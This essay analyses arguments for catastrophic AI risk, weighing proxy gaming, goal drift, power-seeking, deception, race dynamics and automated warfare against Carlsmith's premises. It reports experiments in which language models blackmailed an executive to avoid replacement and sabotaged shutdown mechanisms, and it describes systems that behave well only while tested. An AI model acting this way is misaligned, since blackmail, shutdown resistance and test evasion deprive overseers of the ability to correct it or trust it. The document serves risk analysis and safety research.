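Carlsmith calls this failure "problems with proxies" and explains why it may get worse. People want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions that nobody had thought of. But if they can't predict how a system will reach its objective, they can't predict whether its method will serve their real aim. Human ratings are a proxy too, and a system that understands its raters could earn high marks by hiding things from them or by changing what they like. Some experimental evidence supports the worry that greater capability makes the problem worse. Hadshar describes a study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was faulty,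 sometimes very suddenly.

Proxy gaming makes premise 3 more probable because it is one reason good objectives are hard to instil. But obvious cases contribute little, because premise 3 is about faulty systems that people would still want to deploy. If developers can't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, Carlsmith expects that they will have trouble selling the robots and that few cats will die. Hadshar sees a similar difficulty for any catastrophe caused by proxy gaming, because the fault has to be subtle enough for people to trust the system in a high-stakes setting, and the system then has to go extremely wrong there. In 2023 she considered the evidence for this kind of misbehaviour strong, with more than 70 recorded examples, but none of them was catastrophic.

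Hendrycks and colleagues point out that proxy gaming can also do harm without any power-seeking. The hospital software, a real case, harmed patients for as long as nobody checked its results, but it did nothing to prevent a check. It also illustrates why Carlsmith worries less about such systems, since researchers who looked into the software found the fault and it could not resist correction.

The worst case of proxy gaming in the overview is a very powerful agent that pursues a flawed objective to an extreme, without regard for human life. This case belongs under premise 4 only if the agent took its power. If people gave it the power, perhaps through a gradual handover of control, the harm could be enormous even if premise 4 were false.

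Rogue AIs that don't seek power seem more likely to cause non-existential catastrophes than existential ones. A faulty medical system could plausibly kill many people before anyone traced the deaths to it, but people could then correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede something close to this when they write that an unintended goal need not be a problem while humans have enough power to prevent the harm.

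### Goal drift and "problems with search"

In goal drift, developers succeed in giving a system good goals, but the goals later change, as people's do over a lifetime. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their discussion. It requires systems that keep adapting after training, which they expect because an assistant that never learns anything new is less useful. Groups of agents could drift as well, because the agents might imitate one another, or competition might favour those with certain goals, so that the population's goals change even if no single agent's goals do.

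One way a goal could drift is through intrinsification, in which a system starts to pursue for its own sake something it used to pursue only as a means to another goal. People aren't born wanting money, for example, but it accompanies things they enjoy so regularly that the brain's reward system starts responding to money alone. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, might have the same effect on an AI system. If some condition was usually present when the system succeeded, the system might begin to seek that condition even when it no longer helped.

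Carlsmith has no exact equivalent of goal drift. His "problems with search" come closest, but they arise during training. Developers search among possible systems for those that score well, without setting their objectives directly. Even if the scoring is perfect, they may select a system that has a different objective. Suppose that a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and if someone moves the arrow, it will go to the arrow instead of the exit. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who use birth control. In both examples, the objective was wrong from the start, and new circumstances revealed this without changing the objective.

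Some cases are hard to classify. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. It may have learned the wrong goal during training, or collecting shields may have changed from a means into an end. Hadshar cautions that behaviour alone can't show which goal a system has learned, or whether it has one at all. This is one reason she rated the evidence for goal misgeneralization much lower than the evidence for specification gaming.

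Which premise becomes more probable depends on when the objective goes wrong. An objective that was wrong from the start bears mainly on premise 3, because developers have to find and remove a fault that their tests may not reveal. Drift after deployment bears more on premise 4, because the system can pass every test without any deception and go wrong later. Retraining complicates this because Carlsmith judges a system by its responses to the inputs it meets, and treats changes that people make to its internal workings as a separate problem. His definition covers an agent whose goals shift because of what it encounters during deployment. If they shift because the company retrained it, the company has in effect built a new system, and premises 3 and 4 apply to it afresh.

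Like proxy gaming, goal drift is a split hazard because a system can acquire a harmful goal and pursue it with whatever power it already has.

### Power as a means and as an end

To explain why a system with a bad goal might seek power, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same idea as Carlsmith, that power is useful for almost any goal. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent told to fetch coffee can't do it if it no longer exists. They expect the tendency to be strongest in agents with ambitious goals and little supervision. This mechanism amounts to premise 4 without that premise's claim about damage.

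Both works cite a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated agents. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the other team, but the hiders learned to build shelters from movable blocks. According to Carlsmith, the seekers then learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. He notes that nobody was trying to discourage the agents from grabbing resources, and that the experimenters seem to have wanted to see whether tool use would emerge. The makers of a commercial agent would try hard to prevent such behaviour, so the game is weak evidence about what their training would produce.

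Some critics of the theory object that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that it depends on how easily an agent could get the power. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Bales and colleagues report a harder objection from Ben Goertzel, who argues that power may help with most imaginable goals, but the danger depends on the goals that future systems will really have, which their makers' intentions and training methods will restrict. Other critics accept parts of the thesis. Salib, for example, argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor.

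If power regularly helped an agent earn its reward, the agent could "intrinsify" power, or come to want it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues think such an agent might want power in general, beyond the forms its tasks required. Carlsmith mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside to concentrate on power as a means, but his wording still covers it. Premise 4 requires that the power-seeking arise from problems with the system's objectives, and an unintended desire for power is such a problem. (This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that someone has told to seek power.) The hazard consists entirely of unintended power-seeking, so it is absorbed.

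Intrinsification could still affect the estimates. Goertzel's objection would not apply to an agent that wants power for its own sake, since nobody would need to show that power served its other goals. Some safeguards that Carlsmith considers would also be harder to use. One is to give systems objectives that benefit little from extra resources, and this agent would have the opposite kind of objective. Therefore, a reader who thinks intrinsification is likely has reason to raise the estimate for premise 4 above 65 percent, and perhaps the estimate for premise 5 above 40 percent. So far, though, the case for intrinsified power rests mostly on the analogy with people and money.

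### Deception

A system that seeks power openly will probably meet resistance, so it may have a reason to hide its actions. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that ordinary training can reward deception by accident, because people reward AI systems for answers they believe are right, and those beliefs are sometimes false. A more sophisticated system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, as Volkswagen's engine software did with emissions. The later change in behaviour is called a treacherous turn. Teaching the system more about human values would not prevent one, because a system can know what people want without caring about it, as sociopaths do.

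One of their AI examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. It misled its allies about its plans, but winning at Diplomacy often involves betraying allies. In another example, a robot hand learned to place itself between a camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Carlsmith lists that experiment under problems with proxies, which seems to fit better, since nothing suggests that the robot had any notion of an observer it could fool.

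One of his footnotes gives a more telling example. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced, so after each mutation he measured the new organism in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, and some of them passed the test. This happened without any organism having a plan, because Ofria's test removed only the misbehaviour he could see.

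Deception in the pursuit of power makes premises 3 and 4 more probable because it hides faults from developers. It also matters for premise 5, because Carlsmith expects early failures in weaker systems, which he calls warning shots, to prompt some of the world's corrective efforts. A system that can predict which misdeeds people will catch will commit fewer of those, so there will be fewer warning shots. The response to a warning shot can also fail, because penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies its trainers would detect.

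### Experiments with language-model agents

In 2023, before the security incidents of 2026, Hadshar reviewed the evidence for power-seeking and found strong conceptual arguments but weak experimental support. Language models had said they were willing to gain resources or protect their goals, but they may only have been imitating their training data. Later experiments gave models the means to take such actions.

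*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. In the main scenario, the model controlled an email account and usually had a harmless business goal. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he had a secret it could use against him. Nobody told it to do harm. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

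The main objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position, and they put the secret conspicuously close to the threat. A model might have taken the scenario for a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. To check this, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being evaluated. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely play-acting, and it suggests that a model may look safer in tests it recognises. But the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

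*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested models in a more ordinary setting. The models worked through simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that it was about to shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, in up to 97 percent of runs under some conditions. Some did so even when instructed not to. The wording of the instructions made a large difference.

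Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had already argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that models in an earlier version of this experiment were confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. If they are right, the models' behaviour was unintended but not misaligned, like that of Carlsmith's share-trading system, and premise 4 would not cover it. But confusion may not explain every case, since Schlatter and colleagues found some resistance even under explicit instructions.

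Even if both experiments did show unintended power-seeking, they would support premise 4 only indirectly, since nobody could be harmed in them. They bear more directly on premise 3, because they suggest that training which makes a model useful enough to sell doesn't reliably remove such tendencies. They could also make premise 4 less likely to come true, since developers who take a warning seriously may become more careful about what they deploy. Better results from later models would also be hard to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem.

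## Building and deploying AI despite known danger

A developer whose model resorts to blackmail in a test can fix the fault, withhold the model, or release it unfixed. The AI race, the second of the four sources, is largely about developers who see a danger and go ahead anyway because they expect a rival to overtake them if they don't. Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to coordinate and stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. None of the six premises mentions a race, but Carlsmith treats competition as a reason to believe several of them. It supports some much better than others.

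### Incentives to build and to deploy

Competition adds fairly little support to premise 2, the claim that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. Carlsmith's main doubt about that premise is whether useful work will need strategic planners. If collections of specialised programs work best, a company under competitive pressure will build those instead.

Competition matters more where people could act as a check. In a company that several programs run together, a person could still do one of the steps, such as approving each plan before the programs carry it out. Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful safeguard, but he expects pressure towards full automation as people become the slowest part of the system. A company that keeps its human check will be slower than competitors that drop theirs. Another of his reasons why premise 2 could be false is that developers might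 avoid building strategic planners because such systems are dangerous. A rival's progress makes this restraint harder to maintain.

The effect on premise 3 is larger. That premise compares the difficulty of building a safe APS system with the difficulty of building an unsafe one that somebody would still want to deploy. Competition leaves less time to build the safe system and also makes people willing to deploy riskier ones. Several companies in a race might be tempted to deploy a system that its own testers consider 5 percent likely to seek power, even if no company would be tempted in a calm market. As the number of unsafe systems that people want to deploy grows, it becomes easier to build one of them, and premise 3 becomes more probable.

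A footnote to the appendix gives some idea of how much this matters to Carlsmith. His three-premise version of the argument leaves out the premise about incentives, and he gives the premise about difficulty 35 percent there instead of 40. He explains that without strong incentives, an unsafe system is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy. Since he thinks strong incentives 80 percent likely, one can work out the probability *x* that his figures imply for a world without them:

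0.35 = (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × *x*), so *x* = 0.15.

On these figures, strong incentives raise the probability of premise 3 from 15 to 40 percent. He never states the 15 percent, and it would rise to 20 if his 35 percent were 36. The incentives include ordinary usefulness and profit as well as competition, so competition accounts for only part of the difference.

### The developer who knows

The phrase "superficially attractive" in premise 3 suggests a developer who has been fooled, because the system passed its tests and everyone wrongly believed it was safe. If the premise covered only such developers, it would exclude most of the AI race.

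But Carlsmith doesn't restrict the premise in this way. When he asks why anyone would deploy a system that will seek power, he separates what decision-makers believe about the system from the costs and benefits they care about. A developer with accurate beliefs may still expect to make money before the trouble starts. Others may expect to contain the system, or think the trouble will be small or rare. They may also want to deploy before somebody else deploys a similar system. When he restates premise 3 with his probabilities, he adds that it holds "even if relevant decision-makers don't know" the system is unsafe, and his reasons for believing it include people's willingness to deploy such systems knowingly. "Superficially" perhaps means that the system looks like a good bargain to the people deploying it, but wouldn't if they counted the costs to everyone else.

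Carlsmith illustrates the attraction of using dangerous AI with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists engineer a new species much cleverer than humans, keep the animals in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful and would seize power if that brought them more food, and everybody knows it. Then a pandemic breaks out, and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine quickly. They could also help someone win a seat in the Senate or make a billion dollars. Carlsmith thinks some people would use them despite the risk, and that people who refused would start losing elections and falling behind their competitors. As more people relied on the chimpanzees, the animals would encounter more situations in which seizing power would benefit them.

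Competition is only one reason people might deploy an AI system they know to be dangerous. The first person to ask for a vaccine may have no rival and may simply want to save many dying people. Ending every race between laboratories would therefore not end the temptation to deploy such a system, though it would give people more time to resist it.

### Foreseen but unintended

Premise 4 is also hard to apply when a developer knows the danger, because it concerns power-seeking that the designers did not intend, and it is odd to call an outcome unintended when the people responsible expected it. In footnote 53 of his report, Carlsmith nevertheless counts such an outcome as unintended, though not as unforeseen. He credits the researcher Katja Grace with emphasising these cases and doubts whether anyone will find a principled place to draw the line.

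The alternatives he considers also have problems. "Unwanted" is too broad, because it would include a program's mediocre StarCraft play if its designer wanted it to play better. "Catastrophic" includes disasters in which no system seeks power, but leaves out small attempts to gain power that may add up. Foresight alone is also inadequate, because AlphaGo's designers could not foresee its every move but certainly intended it to play well.

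One can defend his choice by asking whether the developer's plan depends on the power-seeking, a test he doesn't use himself. A driver who speeds to catch a train knows that a crash has become more likely, but doesn't need one to catch the train. Similarly, a laboratory that deploys a risky agent to beat a rival would be glad if the agent never sought power. Most of the cases under the AI race are like this, so the premises cover them.

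The test can count behavior as intended even when nobody asked for it. Suppose a company's trading agent has taught itself to lie to regulators, and the managers notice, do nothing, and come to depend on the profits. The lies are now part of the plan, so the test would count them as intended, and they would no longer help to make premise 4 true. A single agent can also seek power in both intended and unintended ways. If an army orders an agent to take over an enemy's computers, that power-seeking is intended, but if the agent later refuses its own commanders' order to stop, the refusal is unintended.

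The strongest reason to accept footnote 53 is that without it, the 5 percent estimate would have to fall in some cases where nobody was any safer. If foreseen power-seeking counted as intended, premise 4 would be false in a world where every developer understood the danger and raced anyway, no matter how much damage the systems did. The rest of the premise also supports the footnote, since it requires the power-seeking to come from problems with a system's objectives, and a faulty objective is equally faulty whether or not its designers know about it. The premises can therefore cover developers who knowingly deploy dangerous systems, but the boundary remains vague for developers who profit from the power-seeking itself.

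### A 10 percent chance of extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rational leaders may knowingly risk human extinction to avoid losing a war. In their example, military leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI systems if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. Because people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for survival, these leaders may prefer the 10 percent chance of extinction.

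Whether they are right to develop the weapons depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Let the harm from defeat be 1 unit and the harm from extinction be *k* units, and suppose for now that developing the weapons removes any chance of defeat. Holding back has an expected harm of 0.99, and developing has an expected harm of 0.10 × *k*. Developing is therefore the better choice when extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

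A leader who expects to die in a defeat, along with the government and much of the population, may well think extinction less than ten times as bad as defeat. The ratio is much higher for people in neutral countries, whose lives don't depend on who wins, and higher still for anyone who counts future generations. A gamble that is rational for the leader can therefore be terrible for the world. Carlsmith calls this an externality and compares it with carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. He sees an important difference, which is that a severe AI failure could also kill the person who took the risk, perhaps quickly. He doubts that this is enough protection, because people have risked their lives for power, glory, ideology and even scientific discovery. He expects that some actors may accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, chance of their own death.

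The assumption most open to doubt is that developing the weapons prevents defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals tend to match each other's weapons, so nobody gains much advantage and everybody is in more danger. If developing still left a 50 percent chance of defeat, the leaders should go ahead only if extinction were less than 4.9 times as bad as defeat. A country that wins its arms race may also lose control of what it built. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who points out that deterrence reduces attacks but not accidents.

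The overview describes two historical cases of people taking such chances. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Before the first nuclear test, a scientist on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Oppenheimer thought the calculation was probably wrong, but the team was still debating it on the day of the test and went ahead anyway. These cases show that a known chance of enormous harm doesn't always stop a project, though neither quite matches the example. Nuclear war might not have meant extinction, and the physicists had good reason to think the real risk was much lower than 10 percent.

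Hendrycks and colleagues also give a second version of their example, where the 10 percent is the chance of leaking a deadly pathogen from a bioweapons programme that uses AI for its research. The leaders face the same odds and may make the same decision for the same reasons. Only the first version could count towards premises 4 and 5, because the second does not require an AI system that seeks power. The premises therefore cover only part of the pressure to gamble, and how much they cover depends on what the leaders are building.

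### The race model

The 99 percent in the example depends on what the enemy does, and the enemy is making a similar calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each side takes account of the others. Several teams are trying to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world, and a team can go faster by skimping on safety. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of precaution.

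*Racing to the precipice* finds, unsurprisingly, that more teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can more enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill in building the AI. It also finds that the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other, which surprised even its authors.

A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows how information could have this effect. Two teams are equally likely to be ahead, and neither knows which one is. Skipping the safety work raises a team's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, but if it wins this way, it causes a disaster half the time. Each team cares only about winning safely. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of doing so, while a team that rushes against a careful rival has only a 35 percent chance. Against a rival that rushes, a team has a 30 percent chance if it is careful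 and 25 percent if it rushes too. Both teams are therefore careful, and there is no disaster.

If the teams can instead see each other's progress, they know when a race is close enough for haste to change the result, which is the case in 40 percent of races. In those races, the team slightly behind will certainly lose if both stay careful, so it has nothing to lose by rushing. The leader can see this and has to rush too to stay ahead. Half of these close races, or 20 percent of all races, end in disaster, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

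The same example shows why enmity matters. The trailing team loses nothing by taking risks because it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If it valued that victory more than half as much as its own, it would do better to stay behind a careful leader, and the leader could then be careful without losing its lead.

Carlsmith warns that game theory differs from political reality. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and the market punish those who try. The race model probably best describes what could happen where such punishments are missing or where the prize is so large that nobody cares about them, but it can't establish how probable premise 4 is.

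### Is racing in anyone's interest?

People who want their country to race to AGI usually describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view in a table of payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters, and then argues against it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
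| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. The top payoff of 4 stands for what the authors call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things large enough to dominate the whole world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table overstates the payoff from racing. The winner of a race is also exposed to the disasters that racing makes more likely, and may not gain complete domination. Suppose, for illustration, that these problems reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A should still race if B is certain to, because 1 is better than 0. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, and neither has a reason to switch to racing. They accept that racing may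 be right against an opponent who is sure to race, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation or deterrence. Racing also makes the opponent more likely to race.

If they are right, much of the danger comes from mistaken beliefs about what the other side will do, and a race could start even though both sides would prefer to avoid one. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, because better information about a rival's intentions could help. (In the race model, by contrast, information about the other teams' progress is harmful.) A race could still happen, because leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, and a government that expects to dominate the world by winning will behave as though the first table were correct.

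Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that a race could cause, only one of which is a takeover by misaligned AGI. Another is a preventive war, in which a country attacks its rival to stop it from completing AGI. That war could start without anyone building an APS system, as long as one side believed the other was about to build one. It might also make premise 1 less probable by destroying laboratories and data centres. An estimate of the total risk therefore has to include the race both inside and outside the six premises.

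### More developers, more chances to go wrong

A cautious laboratory's decision not to deploy protects the world only if the others decide the same. Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build APS systems, more and more will be able to unless someone actively prevents it. They will differ in how much risk they accept and how far they trust their own tests. He compares this to the winner's curse at an auction, where the buyer is the person who most overestimates the item's value. Similarly, the first developer to deploy may be the one who most underestimates the danger.

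If five developers each take an independent 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. With four developers that chance would be 34 percent, so the fifth can accurately claim that staying out would have lowered the risk by only 7 percentage points.

This is a bad excuse for a leader weighing extinction against defeat. The other developers' gambles reduce the expected harm from the leader's own gamble, since humanity may be lost anyway, but they reduce the expected benefit of avoiding defeat in the same proportion. So the gamble makes sense for the fifth leader in the same cases as for the first, when extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

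Real risks wouldn't be independent. If all five developers use the same training method, with the same hidden flaw, they may all fail or all succeed together, and in the extreme case the total risk is still 10 percent. An early failure could also frighten the rest into stopping. On the other hand, Carlsmith points out that harm from many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe, even if each does only limited damage.

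Competition may also lead some careful developers to deploy a system that fails their own standards because they expect a rival to release something worse. Carlsmith adds that even if these developers refuse to cut corners, others who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, so the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful systems. He is somewhat hopeful because responsible developers may also tend to have more money and talent. Still, competition helps explain why he put premise 4 at 65 percent despite everyone's interest in avoiding a trillion dollars of damage. A few careless developers may be enough to make the premise true, even if most are careful.

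### The overruled risk officer

A company can make the same decision more because of its internal discussions than because of its competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI company whose chief risk officer, hired only because regulations require one, notices that the latest model is worryingly good at hacking. The officer warns that the next model could help criminals break into critical systems. The other executives think their safeguards work well enough, and one says that competitors have done much less. The officer reluctantly signs off on the plan.

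A few months after the release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who has used the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone before. The company blocks that kind of help but changes little else. When the officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive replies that the officer said the same thing last time and everything turned out fine. The officer resigns but has signed an agreement not to criticise the company, so the public hears nothing. A more agreeable successor quickly approves the plans. A month after the new model's release, it emerges that terrorists have used it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

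One executive at this company knew about the danger, and the others had heard the warning but didn't believe it. Carlsmith treats the people who decide on deployment as if they had a single mind, which he says is a simplification. It leaves out the possibility that a company can employ someone to understand a risk and still make its decisions as though nobody did. Many cases of "known danger" may be like this, between the developer who is fooled and the one who knowingly takes the risk. The distinction hardly matters for footnote 53, since nobody at the company wanted the terrorists to succeed.

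The story's outcome counts towards none of the premises, because terrorists cause the catastrophe and the model does only what its users ask. A small change would bring the story under premise 4. If the officer had found that the model was hiding its goals from testers, the executives could still have answered that their safeguards were adequate, that rivals were worse, and that things had turned out fine last time. The organisation's weakness is a split hazard because the organisation would fail in the same way whichever danger the officer had found.

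The chief executive's argument from past success is weak, because two releases without a disaster are only slight evidence that the risk is low. If each release carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, a company still has an 81 percent chance of getting through two unharmed. The executives in the story don't even have two successes, because they counted the bank attack, a near miss, as a success.

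### How developers have behaved

The evidence that competition makes AI companies less careful is mixed, and some of it is weaker than it first appears. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the company's chatbot had threatened users within weeks. They also quote an internal email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later.

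Schillace's reasoning may have been sound for a rude chatbot, since the harm was small and the company could correct the chatbot. The same reasoning would be disastrous for a system that resists correction, because under premise 5 some faults can't be fixed later. The episode shows a habit of mind that would be dangerous with more capable systems, but not that the company would have kept the habit once the stakes were higher.

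Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the history of OpenAI and Anthropic that the good values of the people at these companies "do not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 adopted a structure that allowed limited profits, because it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products as well. The conclusion seems too strong, because needing revenue is different from releasing a system one believes to be unsafe. Those employees also left OpenAI partly over safety, although their departure added another competitor.

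Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a broken promise, which is better evidence. OpenAI had said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems much more intelligent than people. The company disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not kept the commitment. Companies in a race have an obvious reason to cut this kind of safety research, since its benefits come late and go partly to competitors. But the episode doesn't show how much of the decision was due to competition and how much to disagreements inside the company.

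Governments have sometimes encouraged racing. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the American AI Action Plan of 2025 called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless thought in 2025 that a race to AGI had not begun. Their strict definition requires a country to make its decisions about advanced AI mainly with the aim of reaching AGI first.

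Older industries offer evidence on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of haste. Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus and didn't properly test a new control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Carlsmith cites the same crashes to show why companies have reason to be careful, because they cost Boeing about 20 billion dollars directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Both descriptions are right, since competition contributed to the accidents and Boeing lost money after them. The Ford Pinto is a similar case. Ford rushed it to market in the 1970s with a fuel tank that could explode in a collision, and a jury held the company liable only after people had died.

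Punishment after accidents can make an industry safer over time, as long as the industry and its customers survive each one. It could plausibly do the same for AI failures much less severe than those in premise 4. But it can't make AI safer after a permanent loss of control, so a developer that relies on market reactions to learn which risks are unacceptable would learn about that one too late.

### When warnings don't stop the race

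For premise 5 to be true, humanity must fail to correct the problem even after power-seeking systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives competition as one of several reasons why earlier warning shots might not be enough. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably careful developers will know that existing systems are prone to seek power in some realistic circumstances. Others will use the systems anyway, because they think the risk is lower or want the benefits more, and the careful developers will feel pressure to follow.

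He sees climate change as a sobering precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years after that, the problem was still getting worse. He admits that the comparison has limits, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. A government might find it easier to act against a company whose product had emptied a million bank accounts than to cut emissions from power stations around the world.

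Competition also weakens the defence against power-seeking AI. Carlsmith expects people to use well-behaved AI systems to find and stop those that seek power. But if making a system safe costs money or reduces its abilities, which researchers call an alignment tax, the defenders will have worse systems than people who skip the safety work. He thinks only strong coordination would remove this disadvantage. A safety method that works but has a high alignment tax might therefore reduce the probability of premise 3 more than that of premise 5.

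However, people have given up or limited other technologies besides human cloning, despite strong incentives to use them. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to have spread further and been used more by 2021 than they had.

These precedents are harder to apply because premises 4 and 5 are connected. If developers ignore repeated warnings and cause a trillion dollars of damage, the most powerful systems will still belong to companies with a record of ignoring warnings. That is a reason to be more pessimistic about premise 5 than the amount of damage alone would suggest. But a disaster that size could also end the race, by turning voters and governments against it or by convincing developers that nobody can win. Carlsmith's 40 percent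 estimate for premise 5 has to account for both possibilities.

Which reaction prevails may depend on how much time there is. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company copying an AI researcher 10,000 times and running each copy at 100 times human speed, so that decades of progress take a few months. A company in a race would have strong reason to do this. Laws and treaties would still take as long to make as they do now. Carlsmith notes that when progress is that fast, a lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage over everyone else, including the people trying to regain control.

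## Loss of control without power-seeking

In estimating premise 5, Carlsmith imagines people trying to take control back from AI systems that are working to keep it. Three hazards of the AI race could leave people without control even if no system works against them. Militaries might automate retaliation, so that a false alarm could start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Societies might rely on AI for so much that they can no longer manage without it. Competition might spread harmful traits among AI systems, much as natural selection spreads traits among animals.

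Taken literally, premise 5 can't come true in any of these ways, because "some of this power-seeking" refers to the power-seeking in premise 4. If premise 4 is false, there is no such power-seeking to grow. But the outcomes in the last two premises, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe, might come about without power-seeking.

### From faster combat to a flash war

Sensors on a modern battlefield produce more data than commanders can read, and AI systems help by picking out what matters. An army that decides faster forces its enemy to speed up too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to follow the fighting well enough to make decisions and will have to leave them to machines.

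Countries are likely to let AI systems decide when to retaliate, because a country that reacts slowly could lose its weapons before using them. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system that would automatically detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure. A later version might have launched cyberattacks in return without human involvement. If several countries had systems that retaliated automatically, a false alarm in one could trigger a real attack, and the others would respond to it.

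A false alarm of this kind happened on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. The protocol was to treat such a report as a real attack and respond with nuclear weapons. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and ignored it. The cause turned out to be a rare technical malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on, and that an AI system in control could have started a nuclear war.

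How an AI system would have behaved in Petrov's place depends on its design. Petrov prevented a disaster by departing from the protocol, and a machine that followed it would have reported an attack. Engineers could try to design a machine to flag possible false alarms, but they would need some idea in advance of what a malfunction would look like.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a human check can matter. Suppose two rivals each get a serious false alarm once every ten years on average, and their officers recognise 95 percent of them. A false alarm then leads to an attack about once a century. If machines retaliate without any check, such an attack happens about once every five years. The chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from about 10 percent to about 86 percent. Automation would reduce the risk if machines were better than officers at recognising false alarms,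 but there are few real cases to test them on.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the last step, escalation, with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and turned ordinary market movements into a crash that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. They worry that a "flash war" could escalate the same way. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can escalate faster than people can react, but weaker evidence about war. Trading programs interact all day, whereas weapons would respond to each other only if both governments had allowed them to fire without human approval. The market also recovered quickly, whereas deaths in a war would be permanent.

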